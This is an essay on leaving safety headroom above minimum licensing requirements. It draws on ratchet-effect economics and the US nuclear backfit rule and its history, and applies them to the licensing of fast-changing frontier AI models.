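# Leaving room above minimum requirements when licensing frontier AI

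## Minimum requirements, safety margins and the room between them

Governments license many hazardous technologies. Before a company may run a nuclear reactor, sell an airliner or market a new medical device, an official body has to approve the design against requirements that the law sets in advance. Designers often exceed those requirements. They may expect the rules to tighten, have a reputation to protect, or know more than the regulator about what could go wrong. A regulator that notices the better practice can write it into the rules, so that every designer must follow it, or leave it to the designer who added it, who may later change or remove it.

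A binding rule extends good practice to firms that would never have adopted it, and stops the firms that did from abandoning it. But it also fixes in law a measure that may look mistaken in five years, and designers who see this happen learn that whatever they do voluntarily will later become compulsory. Nuclear power and aviation have long faced this problem. It has become pressing for artificial intelligence, where current bills in the United States would set a federal safety minimum for systems whose abilities change from month to month.

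### Margin, minimum and headroom

A *license* is the official permission required to build, release or operate a product. The *minimum requirement* is the level of safety, or the specific measure, that the law requires. The *safety margin* is the distance between how a system performs and the point at which it becomes unsafe. *Headroom*, which has no fixed legal meaning, is the part of that margin above the minimum requirement. The designer may change the headroom without breaking the law.

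Suppose smoke would block a building's stairs 20 minutes after a fire starts, the law requires that everyone be able to get out within 10 minutes, and the architect has designed the building to empty in 6. The safety margin is the 14 minutes between everyone getting out and smoke blocking the stairs, and the headroom is the 4 minutes between the evacuation time and the legal limit. The architect could narrow a staircase so that evacuation takes 8 minutes and still comply with the law. If evacuation took 11 minutes, the building would be illegal, even though everyone would be out 9 minutes before smoke blocked the stairs.

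To *absorb* headroom is to use it up, which either the fire authority or the building's owner can do. The authority may see that many new buildings empty in six minutes and *codify* the practice, or make it a binding rule, by cutting the legal limit from ten minutes to six. Or the owner may add floors until the building takes the full ten minutes to empty. Both use up the headroom, but people get out four minutes sooner under the six-minute limit. A *ratchet* is a rule or habit that lets requirements move in only one direction, as when the limit can fall from ten minutes to six but never rise again. Some legal systems restrain this, as the backfit rule for US nuclear plants does by limiting new requirements on plants that already have a license.

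Headroom belongs to the designer, and is easily confused with *regulator's discretion*, which is the regulator's freedom to change or interpret requirements. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, in a chapter of Le Coze and Journé's *The Regulator–Regulatee Relationship in High-Hazard Industry Sectors* (2024), notes that a rule's design determines both how much flexibility the firm gets and how much discretion the regulator gets. A rule change can increase the regulator's discretion without giving the firm more flexibility. If "within 10 minutes" were replaced with "promptly", the looser wording would give freedom to the inspector rather than the architect. An inspector who read "promptly" as five minutes would make the six-minute building illegal without any change in the law, and the architect could not have known beforehand whether the design had four minutes of headroom or none. A waiver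 that lets an eleven-minute building open is also discretion, since the owner has no right to it.

### Three ways to write a requirement

How much headroom a designer has depends heavily on how the regulator words the minimum. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a report by a committee of the US National Academies published by the Transportation Research Board, sorts rules into four types by whether they command an action or a result, and whether they target one contributor to an accident or the accident as a whole. One type consists of general duties, such as an employer's duty to keep a workplace free from recognized hazards, and liability after the fact. In Coglianese's account, this type usually serves as a backstop to other rules. Licensing relies mainly on the other three.

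A regulator can specify the safety measures firms must take, such as which type of valve to install, which grade of steel to use and how often to inspect equipment. Inspectors can easily check compliance with such rules. A firm can add to the required measures, for instance by installing a second valve, but without a waiver it cannot substitute a different device that works better. Prescriptive rules suit hazards that are well understood and similar across firms. They became less suitable for offshore drilling as rigs moved into deeper water and grew more varied. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, investigators faulted the US rules for targeting risk factors one at a time, and critics said the approach had encouraged a checklist mentality among operators. The Transportation Research Board records that regulators had proposed a broader rule in 2006 and finished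 it about six months after the explosion.

Alternatively, the regulator sets a performance level, such as a cap on sulfur dioxide emissions or a time limit for emptying a building, and leaves the method to the designer. Only this approach lets outsiders see headroom as a number. But Coglianese warns that where the regulator cannot monitor the result well, firms can meet the figure while defeating its purpose. A firm that has learned to do well on the test may also appear to have headroom that does not exist.

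The broader offshore rule belonged to the last type, which requires a management process. Drilling operators now have to analyze their own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and keep the plan up to date. Food processors and large chemical plants work under similar duties. People often call these rules "performance-based", and the committee objects to the label, because such rules demand no particular level of safety at all. They oblige a firm to study its risks and act on what it finds. Nearly every technical choice stays with the firm, so the headroom is very large, and it is also very hard to see. A regulator without skilled staff cannot tell a serious plan from one that somebody wrote to fill a binder. (If the law goes further and obliges the firm to keep to its own plan, the plan becomes a minimum that the firm has written for itself, and every promise in it uses up some headroom.)

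The record doesn't show which design works best. The committee found that claims about the advantages of each type are too often anecdotal, and that for rare catastrophes, accident data can seldom be used to determine whether a rule has lowered the risk. Most real regimes mix the types.

### The ratchet effect

Soviet factory managers faced the same problem as the designer who does too well. A factory that met or beat its target got a higher one for later years, which weakened the manager's reason to make an effort now, as Bhaskar explains in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, described basing future targets partly on current performance as an almost universal feature of economic planning. He modeled the enterprise as weighing the reward for a good year against the harder targets that would follow.

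Weitzman took the planner's way of revising targets as given. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (working paper 1983, journal article 1985), asked what happens when the planner makes no promise about the future and does what looks best in each period. The firm in the model is either productive or unproductive, and only the firm knows which. The planner offers a payment that rises with output, observes what the firm produces, and then sets new terms for a second period. A productive firm that produces a lot reveals that it is productive, and the new terms leave it with no surplus. If it produces less, it can pass for an unproductive firm and get easier terms.

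A productive firm that imitates an unproductive one gives up some profit, A, in the first period. If the planner is then sure that the firm is unproductive, the firm gains G in the second period, which it weights by δ, the value it places on the future. The firm shows what it can do when A is greater than δG, and hides its ability some or all of the time when A is smaller. Firms therefore hide more when they put more weight on the future or give up less profit by hiding.

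The model applies more closely to safety rules than its Soviet setting suggests. Freixas and colleagues point out that output in their model can stand for "excess production above a minimum level", which is essentially headroom, with direct controls enforcing the minimum. They also show that the planner would never lose by committing in advance, because it could commit to whatever it was going to do anyway. They give reasons why planners still fail to commit, which also apply to any safety agency: the promise may not be credible, a successor may not honor it, a plan covering many firms for many years is expensive to write, and new information keeps arriving. The last reason is surely the most important for a safety regulator, because nobody wants it to promise to ignore what it learns.

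Targets may still be worth revising. The same paper reports a result by the economist Bengt Holmström that a revision procedure does better than a fixed scheme despite the ratchet effect. Firms also sometimes want tougher standards. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, modeled a regulator that announces a standard, watches firms develop cleaner technology, and then adjusts the standard to match. A single firm innovates less, as is usual in such models, because success brings a tougher rule. Competing firms also have a reason to innovate more, since a firm that can meet a tough standard at low cost gains when its rivals must meet it too. Whirlpool, for example, invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency rules. By contrast, analysts have accused carmakers of deliberately slowing their work on emissions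 technology in the 1970s to delay the US standards. Puller finds that a regulator unable to commit to a standard in advance can sometimes get more clean technology out of an industry than one that can. However, the model assumes that research reliably pays off and that everyone knows the costs and benefits, so it does not apply to measures that turn out not to work.

In a labor-market experiment, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011, *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*) found substantial ratchet effects without competition and almost none with it. This result is less encouraging for licensing than for the labor market, because a firm that needs permission from one national authority cannot take its business to another.

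### A safeguard that may prove useless

In these models, the firm fears that the regulator will take away its gains. A designer also worries about having to keep a measure after everyone has learned that it does nothing. A two-period model is enough to show how much this matters.

Suppose that a safeguard costs a firm 10 per period and brings it 14, perhaps because customers pay more for a safer product. After the first period everyone finds out whether it really works. With probability p it proves useless, and from then on it brings in nothing. A firm that is free to drop it earns 4 in the first period, then 4 again if the safeguard works and 0 if it doesn't:

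4 + 4(1 − p) = 8 − 4p

Now suppose that the regulator sees the safeguard in use, codifies it after the first period, and never repeals it. If the safeguard proves useless, the firm must go on paying 10 for nothing:

4 + 4(1 − p) − 10p = 8 − 14p

A firm that never adopts the safeguard earns 0 from it and gives the regulator nothing to codify. The free firm therefore always adopts, since its expected gain of 8 − 4p never falls below 4. The firm that expects the rule adopts only while 8 − 14p is positive, so p must be below 4/7, or about 0.57. At p = 0.5 it still expects to gain 1, compared with 6 for the free firm. At p = 0.6 it expects to lose 0.4, so it doesn't adopt, and the public goes without the safeguard even in the period when it seemed to work. Below the threshold the rule does less damage, because the firm still adopts and the expected loss from codifying is the 10p that comes from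 running a useless safeguard.

A p above one half would be absurd for a fire door, but it is more plausible for a safeguard on a new kind of software. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives the example of a seemingly obvious protection, a ban on using race as a variable in AI models. A model can still learn to discriminate from zip codes and other data that correlate with race, and the ban may also keep developers from finding and fixing the bias. A rule like that would be worse than useless, and a firm would do better not to be bound by it.

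The same example can also support the opposite conclusion. If the safeguard still costs the firm 10 per period but a rival skips it and undercuts the firm, the firm's benefit falls from 14 to 8. The firm now loses 2 per period on the safeguard, so it drops it. If the safeguard was worth 50 per period to the public, the public loses 50 while the firm saves 2. Leaving the firm headroom does not help, because the rival has made the safeguard unprofitable. Of the regulator's two choices, only a rule keeps the safeguard in place. If the rule also binds the rival and the benefit returns to 14, the firm may even ask for the rule, as Whirlpool did.

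Which case applies depends on the chance that the measure goes bad and on the gap between its value to the public and its value to the firm. When the gap is large, even a clumsy rule can be worth having. If we count only the public's 50 and the firm's 10, a rule that can never be repealed is still worth having in the second period as long as 50(1 − p) is greater than 10, which holds for any p below 0.8. A rule that lapsed as soon as the evidence turned against the measure would be better, because it would bind the rival and also give the firm back its 8 − 4p. But firms would have to believe that the regulator will let the rule lapse, which raises the commitment problem again.

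### Why AI sharpens the choice

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer's *safety framework* is its written account of how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Any practice in it that the law doesn't require is headroom. Licensing has traditionally relied on *fixed certification*, which approves one version of a product against rules set at one date. This suits AI models poorly because a developer can train an approved model further, customers can connect it to tools it lacked during testing, and people will use it in ways no tester thought of. The obvious alternative is *adaptive certification*, which provides in advance for changes in the product, the rules or both, but someone then has to specify which changes it covers.

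Even when a model is unchanged, the software around it can make a large difference to its test score. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official setup of a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-3, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI ran the same model through its own interface, which keeps the reasoning and summarizes older material, and reported a score above that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored about 30%. A regulator that had approved the model based on the lower score would have approved something much weaker than what customers could use.

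The test itself shows how quickly a fixed measure goes out of date. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes each task as a small turn-based game on a grid, with no instructions or stated goal. The player has to work out the rules and the aim by acting, and the score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. People can solve every game, but frontier models scored below 1% in March 2026. Two models examined closely in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* scored 0.43% and 0.18%. By July 24 Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The foundation's first test of this kind, from 2019, had lasted about five years.

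AI models improved about as fast at mathematics. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath test in early 2026, and the company's later model, Claude Fable 5, scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

If a legislature had put extra duties in March on any model scoring above 20% on ARC-AGI-3, the rule would have covered no models when it passed and the best ones four months later. ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system copes with unfamiliar problems, so a high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, but a threshold on a test of dangerous abilities could go out of date in the same way. Tests also become less reliable because developers train on similar material. The ARC Prize Foundation found that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct color code for the foundation's older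 puzzles in its reasoning, although the prompt did not mention the code. This strongly suggests that the model's training data included such puzzles.

Rising capability also moves the danger point closer to the minimum, which the building example leaves out. In that example, the smoke always took 20 minutes to block the stairs. With AI, it is as if the smoke came a little sooner every month. The six-minute design keeps its four minutes of headroom while the safety margin shrinks, and a minimum that nobody updates can end up past the danger point.

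Coglianese and Crum conclude that fixed rules and uniform tests are the wrong main tools for regulating AI. They argue that regulation works by generalizing, so it needs a fairly stable class of products whose causes of harm people understand reasonably well, and that AI offers neither. They accept ordinary performance tests for narrow uses, such as an AI-assisted car brake. For other uses they want management rules, which they compare to a leash: the firm has room to move, but a person has to keep hold of the handle. This answers the problem of useless safeguards persuasively, but it is weaker against rivals who skip safeguards, because management rules leave most technical choices to firms that may be racing each other. The approach therefore depends heavily on whether the regulator can tell when a developer has stopped keeping its AI under control.

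Models that keep learning while people use them would make all of this harder. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) wrote in December 2025 that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that could update itself through everyday use, although several were trying. If one succeeds, the computing power used in a model's original training, which some laws use to decide which models to cover, will become a poorer guide to what the model can do. After a few months of use in a university laboratory, a model would no longer be the one audited before release. Each user's copy might also develop differently, which would leave at least as many models to regulate as there are users.

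Control over the safety margin would also pass from the developer to the people who use the model. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that takes effective steps against racial discrimination, a software company that adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent whose daily use slowly teaches it to discriminate. The agent has used up the developer's safety margin without knowing it existed, and it is far from clear who should be liable. Rules on the developer's conduct as a company would face the same problem, because the model changes after the developer has released it. Wilf-Townsend expects pressure either for continuous monitoring of individual copies, which raises privacy problems, or for rules on how developers allow their models to change.

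## US nuclear plants and the rule that limits new requirements

The ratchet effect was unusually expensive for American reactor builders. During the 1970s federal regulators turned a short list of expectations into a long list of detailed requirements, and they imposed many of these on plants that were already half built. The regulator was the Atomic Energy Commission until 1975 and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) after that. In 1985 the NRC revised its backfit rule to limit what it may demand of a plant that already has its permit. The rule is still in force, but it protects only part of a designer's headroom.

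### How good ideas became requirements

In the early years, a utility applying to build a reactor faced few specific requirements. It had to file a safety analysis and convince the regulator's staff, without knowing how much would be enough. According to Nichols and Wildavsky's *Nuclear Power Regulation* (1987), which drew on interviews with NRC staff, reviewers then kept asking for more information, the utilities told them to ask more precise questions, and the staff drew up a standard format for applications. Applications became more alike and much more detailed. When the agency's specialists met a new problem, or a new solution to an old one, they added it to what applications had to cover.

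The staff treated voluntary improvements the same way. If one utility or supplier adopted a new safety practice that seemed important, the staff urged the rest of the industry to adopt it too. Some of these practices became formal requirements. Others went into regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the rules. The guides aren't binding, but a utility that wanted to do something else had to persuade the reviewers, and a company paying interest on a half-finished plant had good reason to avoid the delay. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff counted 21 such guides in 1971 and 143 in 1978, according to *Can America Build Nuclear Again*, from the think tank AEI.

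Industry codes written by engineering committees also tended to get stricter, because a committee that learned of a stronger way to build something usually adopted it. The NRC made some of these codes legally binding. By the 1980s, a plant's specifications could set how many times a worker had to turn a particular screw. Reason's *The New Nuclear Energy Revolution* recounts how a fire at the Browns Ferry plant and a sudden cooling of the Rancho Seco reactor also led to tighter rules and to changes at existing plants.

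Meeting a stricter earthquake standard is fairly cheap while a plant is being designed but far more expensive after it is built. Owners of older plants with small containment buildings had to fit extra pipe supports into already tight spaces, so maintenance jobs took longer and workers were likely to receive more radiation.

This history shows that regulators raised requirements about as fast as designers added margin above them. It is weaker evidence that designers held improvements back. Nichols and Wildavsky describe surprised and angry utilities but give no example of one that hid a good idea to keep it from becoming a rule.

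### How much of the cost came from safety rules

Nuclear plant costs rose by nearly 18% a year in the 1970s, according to the National Regulatory Research Institute, NRRI (1980). At that rate, costs grow roughly fivefold in ten years. The institute expected the Shoreham plant on Long Island to cost at least five times the original estimate. Coal plants were getting more expensive too, so early researchers used coal as a measure of the general trend in power plant construction costs. A Harvard and MIT team found that nuclear construction costs rose two to three times as fast as coal's between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s, according to Komanoff in Multinational Monitor (1986).

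Komanoff's 1981 book *Power Plant Cost Escalation* compared 46 nuclear units completed from 1971 to 1978 with 116 coal units completed from 1972 to 1977. He used regression, which estimates how cost varies with one feature of a plant while holding the others constant. He estimated that between 1971 and 1978, costs rose 142% for nuclear plants and 68% for coal plants after inflation, so the cost of nuclear plants relative to coal plants rose about 44%. Building bigger reactors helped less than the industry had hoped. Doubling a plant's size cut its cost per kilowatt by only 13%, and the extra construction time that large plants needed cancelled most of that saving.

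Komanoff blamed the increase mainly on expanding safety requirements, but his equation didn't measure them directly. It used the growth of the nuclear industry as a proxy, on the theory that regulators demanded more of each reactor as the number of reactors rose. The industry grew every year, but so did several other things that might raise costs, such as management problems on ever larger sites. The regression can't separate these effects, so his percentages are good evidence of how much costs rose but much weaker evidence of why.

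Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), whose figures AEI reports, compared reactors finished before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 with reactors that were under construction at the time and opened later. The later reactors had a median cost 2.8 times as high and took 2.2 times as long to build. These are "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, so the gap doesn't come from borrowing for longer. AEI attributes it to redesign and rework. The trend that Komanoff had already measured probably explains some of it, since costs were rising steeply before the accident.

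Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, traced costs through a plant's accounts. They first plotted the costs of 107 US plants and found that the cost of a plant rose by a factor of about 2.15 with each doubling of the country's nuclear capacity, whereas industry forecasts usually assume that costs fall with experience. To see whether averages hid progress on particular designs, they then examined four standard designs. Costs had risen for all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

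Next they split the cost of one common Westinghouse design into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase. This figure shows which costs rose, but not why. The federal database behind it lists many reasons, including new safety rules, repeated design changes to satisfy them, redoing finished work, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale. Most of these involve regulation. Advocates of lighter regulation, such as the Institute for Progress, cite the 72% and then blame growing regulatory requirements, but nobody has worked out how much of it each reason caused.

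The study estimates the effect of safety rules themselves only for the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around a reactor. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the rise to safety staff and procedures interfering with construction work. Other causes had little to do with regulators. In a survey of workers at six plants, missing materials and tools accounted for 27% of unproductive time. Later, Westinghouse switched to a design that air can cool without pumps, which required a steel shell five times as thick. The company chose this design itself, partly for safety, so whether the thicker shell counts as a cost of safety rules is debatable.

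The 30% is probably low for the containment building, because the researchers counted safety effects under other categories when they could not separate them out. It can't be applied to whole plants, since the building's direct cost was only 3% to 4% of the total in 1976 and 1987.

People still disagree about what caused the rest of the cost increase. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* argues that commentators overrate the lack of standard designs as a cause and underrate regulation, and the finding that repeat builds got more expensive gives this some support. Komanoff has since changed sides on nuclear power and now puts much of the blame on builders. *Nuclear Power* (Komanoff, 2026) describes a new study by Komanoff and James Boucher that forecasts an average cost of at most $8,200 per kilowatt for new US reactors. That is half of what Georgia Power spent on its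 last two reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4. Komanoff and Boucher attribute that overrun to incompetent management. Regulation was clearly a large cause of the historical rise, but there is no reliable figure for its share of the cost of a whole plant.

### Can more safety equipment make a plant less safe?

Nichols and Wildavsky's more fundamental complaint, beyond cost, was that each new safety device interacts with everything already in the plant, so adding devices one at a time can make the whole plant more dangerous. For example, engineers protect pipes from earthquakes by anchoring them with shock absorbers called snubbers. One NRC inspector complained that "four snubbers have become 4,000 or 5,000 snubbers". Snubbers can fail, they get in the way of inspections, and they hold pipes so rigidly that ordinary heating and cooling puts more strain on the metal. Every reactor goes through that heating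 and cooling, while very few will go through a major earthquake.

Filling a containment building with nitrogen involves a similar tradeoff. The nitrogen stops hydrogen from burning after an accident, but inspectors must then wear breathing gear in hot, cramped spaces where equipment can snag their air lines. They will inspect less, and may miss a crack that could lead to an accident.

Inspectors also could not keep up with the detailed rules. One inspector, responsible for two construction sites with 7,500 workers in total, said it was impossible to look at even 1% of the work. After Three Mile Island, the NRC moved staff from routine inspections to the new requirements. Its representatives later told Congress that they had completed only about 30% of the required inspections at the Indian Point plant in New York, which had a leak in 1982. Nichols and Wildavsky suggest that moving staff away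 from inspections may have contributed to the leak.

Three Mile Island is also the best evidence for letting regulators add requirements. The NRC had guarded against the sudden break of a large pipe, but the accident was a series of smaller failures that the operators misunderstood. The presidential commission that investigated it rejected the idea that regulators could keep a plant safe by watching only certain parts of it. Before the accident, many utilities had considered training and management none of the regulator's business, and the plant's existing safety margin did not cover operators who misread their instruments. The NRC probably could not have fixed these problems across the industry without new requirements.

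Hydrogen burned inside the containment building during the Pennsylvania accident, and the NRC then decided that new plants must withstand a burn at least that large. The Tennessee Valley Authority calculated that the building at its new Sequoyah plant could take three times the pressure that the old rules required, but it would have survived a burn like the one in Pennsylvania by only a small margin. The authority proposed igniters that would burn off hydrogen before much could build up. The building's extra strength was useful because it covered a danger that the regulator had underestimated, but the new rule then made nearly all of that strength a requirement.

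The two arguments conflict less than they seem. Nichols and Wildavsky wanted fewer detailed specifications and more general performance standards, and they accepted that regulators had to look at the whole plant. Their examples show that a new requirement can do harm, which is a reason to examine each one before imposing it, but not that the requirements added after 1979 made plants less safe overall. Komanoff spoke at a large anti-nuclear rally six weeks after the accident, but he now calls the safety record of US reactors since then superlative.

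### What the backfit rule requires

The backfit rule requires the NRC to do that examination. The agency must first decide whether a demand is a backfit. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Backfitting* section, 10 CFR 50.109, a demand is a backfit if it would change a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organization and results from a new regulation or a new staff interpretation of an existing one. It must also come after a cutoff date, which for newer plants is usually the date of the construction permit or license. If the rule didn't cover staff interpretations, the agency could avoid it by leaving a regulation's text alone and reading it more strictly.

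For most backfits, the staff must then write an analysis covering whichever of nine listed factors are relevant, including the change in risk to the public, the radiation dose to workers, the cost of installation and downtime, and the effect of added complexity on safety. The Commission can require the change only if it finds, based on this analysis, that the change would bring a "substantial increase" in overall protection and that the increase justifies the direct and indirect costs at that plant. A change that adds very little protection therefore fails even if it is cheap.

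The NRC does not have to meet these tests in two situations, according to its staff's *Backfitting Guidelines* (Allison, Conran and Trottier, 1990). The first is when a change is needed to bring a plant into compliance with its license, the rules or the owner's own written commitments. The second is when a change concerns adequate protection, the basic level of safety that the law requires of every plant. The Commission must order any change a plant needs to reach that level, whatever it costs, and may redefine the level without weighing cost. The staff must still document their reasons in both situations.

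The words "written commitments" create a risk for a utility that builds in more safety than the rules require. Suppose a utility adds a backup pump that no rule requires and promises in a letter to the NRC to keep it running. If the pump later falls into disuse, the agency can order the utility to restore it without showing that the pump is worth the money. A utility that installs the same pump without making a promise keeps the rule's protection. The rule therefore gives nuclear operators an awkward incentive to avoid committing in writing to voluntary safety measures.

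In surveys in 1989 and 1990, licensees also complained that the NRC treated optional actions as requirements, and worried that the agency would think badly of them if they declined or appealed. A formal limit on new requirements doesn't remove that sort of pressure.

### A worked example

To compare safety with cost, the NRC assigns a dollar value to radiation dose. It measures a population's dose in person-rem. If 1,000 people each receive one rem, the population's dose is 1,000 person-rem. In its 2022 guidance, the agency valued each avoided person-rem at $5,200, in 2014 dollars.

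Suppose a new valve would cut the chance of a severe accident at one plant from 3 in 100,000 per year to 2 in 100,000, that such an accident would expose the surrounding population to 2 million person-rem, and that the plant has 20 years left to run. The expected dose avoided is

0.00001 × 2,000,000 × 20 = 400 person-rem

At $5,200 each, that is worth $2.08 million, or $104,000 a year for 20 years. Economists count later benefits for less, so whether a $1.5 million valve passes the cost test depends on the discount rate. It passes comfortably with no discounting and just passes at 3%, which makes the benefits worth about $1.55 million today. It fails at 7%, which makes them worth about $1.10 million.

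Downtime can matter even more. If electricity sells for $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt plant loses $960,000 in sales for every day it is idle. Unless workers can install the valve during a planned shutdown, two days of lost sales would cancel nearly all of the benefit, even before discounting. A full analysis would also count avoided property damage and the radiation dose to workers, which might justify the valve. Even then, the Commission would have to judge, without a formula, whether the increase in protection was substantial.

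If the Commission decided that the plant lacked adequate protection without the valve, none of this arithmetic would matter.

### When cost may not count

This last point comes from a lawsuit by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, against the 1985 version of the backfit rule. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck that version down. The court read the Atomic Energy Act as creating two levels of safety. The NRC must ensure adequate protection and may not consider cost when it decides what that requires. It may also demand more than adequate protection, and may consider cost when deciding whether to do so. The 1985 rule was ambiguous about whether cost could also influence what counted as adequate protection.

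The NRC issued a new version of the rule in 1988 that states the exceptions plainly, and the court upheld it. If several methods would provide adequate protection, the plant's owner ordinarily chooses among them, but if the NRC has to prescribe one, it may still consider cost.

The judgment settled which decisions may involve cost, but the distinction depends heavily on the phrase "adequate protection", which has no numerical definition. The Commission can exempt an expensive measure it wants from the cost test by finding that adequate protection requires it, or classify a measure it doesn't want as an extra and reject it based on the cost analysis. The agency's 2015 vote on accident guidelines depended largely on that classification. The backfit rule therefore leaves the Commission much discretion to move the minimum, so an owner can't be sure how far above it a plant is.

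The rule also does little for a company that has not yet received its permit. If regulators like a safety feature at an existing plant, they can require it in future designs without making a backfit case for each one. The designer who introduced the feature may therefore face new demands on its next project, even though the rule protects the existing plant from them.

### The July 2026 proposal

In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding changes to a reactor's design once construction has begun. The NRC responded in July 2026 with a proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The part that responds to this instruction covers certified designs, which the NRC approves once so that many utilities can use them. These designs have their own limits on new requirements, separate from the backfit rule.

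The NRC may currently change a certified design on any of seven grounds, including that the change would make plants more alike. The proposal would remove only that ground, which is a modest restriction. The agency could still order changes for safety reasons. These would apply to every plant using the design, so the plants would stay largely alike.

The proposal would do more to help owners who want to make changes. Vogtle 3 and 4 are the only plants built and brought into commercial operation under the current process for combined construction and operating licenses. During construction, the NRC had to review nearly 200 license amendments, and some of the material needing approval was as minor as a bibliography. Under the proposal, owners could depart from the main descriptions of a certified design without asking first if the change stayed within set safety criteria. For changes to operating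 plants more generally, they could use numerical risk estimates to show that a change raised risk only minimally. In both cases, the owner would first judge whether a change is small enough, so the NRC's inspectors would have to catch any mistakes.

One part of the proposal would tighten control over which safety features owners may remove. Some certified designs include features for severe accidents that go beyond the usual design requirements. In 2012, NRC staff noticed that an owner could sometimes permanently take such a feature out of service without prior approval, because the test for whether a change needed approval covered only accidents in which damage spreads outside the reactor vessel. The proposal would extend the test to all severe accidents.

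The public could comment until August 31, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said in July that the Commission aimed to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027, as Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported.

The agency is also reconsidering some existing requirements on the basis of cost. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* describes a separate proposal to drop a rule that makes designers show that a reactor could survive the impact of a large airliner. The NRC had not quantified the benefits when it adopted that rule, and has now concluded that the added safety would not justify the cost for future reactors. The backfit rule would not prevent the change, because it generally doesn't apply when the agency relaxes a requirement.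 If the change goes through, designers could still build reactors to withstand an airliner impact, but that strength would become headroom, and they could later leave it out.

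## Accident guidelines and extra reactor safety left out of US rules

The NRC has twice voted to leave extra safety to the companies that build and run reactors. In March 2011 it decided to judge much safer new reactors by the same risk limits as old ones, which lets their owners trade some of the extra safety for more flexible operation. In August 2015 it refused to require plants to maintain their guidelines for handling a damaged reactor core, or to require extra safety features in new designs. NRC staff had recommended tighter control each time.

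### Guidelines for a damaged core

Operators follow a plant's ordinary emergency procedures to keep the core from overheating. If that fails and the fuel is damaged, they turn to severe accident management guidelines, which help with decisions such as whether to release gas from the containment building before the pressure breaks it. The industry began a voluntary program on severe accidents in 1990. In the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2015), Chairman Stephen Burns said the agency accepted the program in 1994. Commissioner Jeff Baran cited a January 1995 letter in which the staff accepted the industry's commitment instead of pursuing requirements.

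Every plant had guidelines in place by the end of 1998. In 2000 the NRC introduced a new inspection system, and its staff decided not to inspect the guidelines regularly because they were voluntary and had no basis in regulation. After an earthquake and tsunami knocked out most of the electrical power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in March 2011, the NRC sent inspectors to review the guidelines at every US plant.

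All the plants still had the guidelines, but some had neglected them badly. At one site, the conditions under which operators start using the guidelines had not changed since 1998, although later changes to the plant, such as increases in power output, directly affected those conditions. At another, 8 of the 33 members of the emergency organization were not qualified on the guidelines, and two of the four site emergency directors had no training in them. A third site had never fully adopted the version from the 1990s and had not held a drill since 1998.

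For more than ten years these owners had been free to improve their guidelines as evidence came in, but some didn't, even when their own plants changed. This headroom shrank without anyone having to decide to reduce it, because no one was checking. The owners may not have noticed how much they had lost.

### The staff's case for a rule

In July 2011, an NRC task force recommended that the agency make the guidelines compulsory. The task force added that the inspections did not show that the guidelines would have failed in an accident. In April 2015, NRC staff sent the Commission a draft rule that would have required plants to develop the guidelines, keep them up to date and train people to use them.

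The staff gave two main reasons for making the guidelines mandatory. Fukushima had shown how uncertain earthquake and flood risks are, and how bad the consequences can be when a plant's design underestimates them. The voluntary program had also not fully worked, and the NRC could enforce upkeep of the guidelines only if they were required. The draft rule was closer to a management rule than a technical specification. It would have required owners to maintain their guidelines without freezing the contents, so there was little danger of locking in a mistaken measure.

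The harder problem was the backfit rule, which requires a substantial gain in safety that justifies the cost. The available figures put the risk from severe accidents so low that hardly any measure could reduce it enough to pass. The staff replied that these figures came from a study for a different rule. The study covered only two types of containment, left out some of the ways a core can be damaged, and was never meant to measure the value of guidelines. A proper estimate would have taken several new risk studies, which the staff had no time to do. So they relied partly on a benefit they couldn't quantify, stronger *defense in depth*, meaning several independent layers of protection so that safety never depends on one.

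The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, made points that supported both sides. It agreed that the figures were too limited to show the guidelines' value across all US plants. It also wrote that everyone wanted the guidelines, and that the only question was whether to maintain them through a rule or a stronger voluntary program. Because plants would very probably never need the guidelines, it warned against requirements that imposed needless work or distracted from more important safety matters.

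### Three votes against and one in favor

Burns voted against the requirement because, since 2011, the plants had corrected the problems that inspectors found and the industry had updated its guidelines with lessons from Fukushima. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, had also offered written commitments from every site. Burns accepted defense in depth as a legitimate argument, but thought a rule would add too little of it to what a voluntary program already provided.

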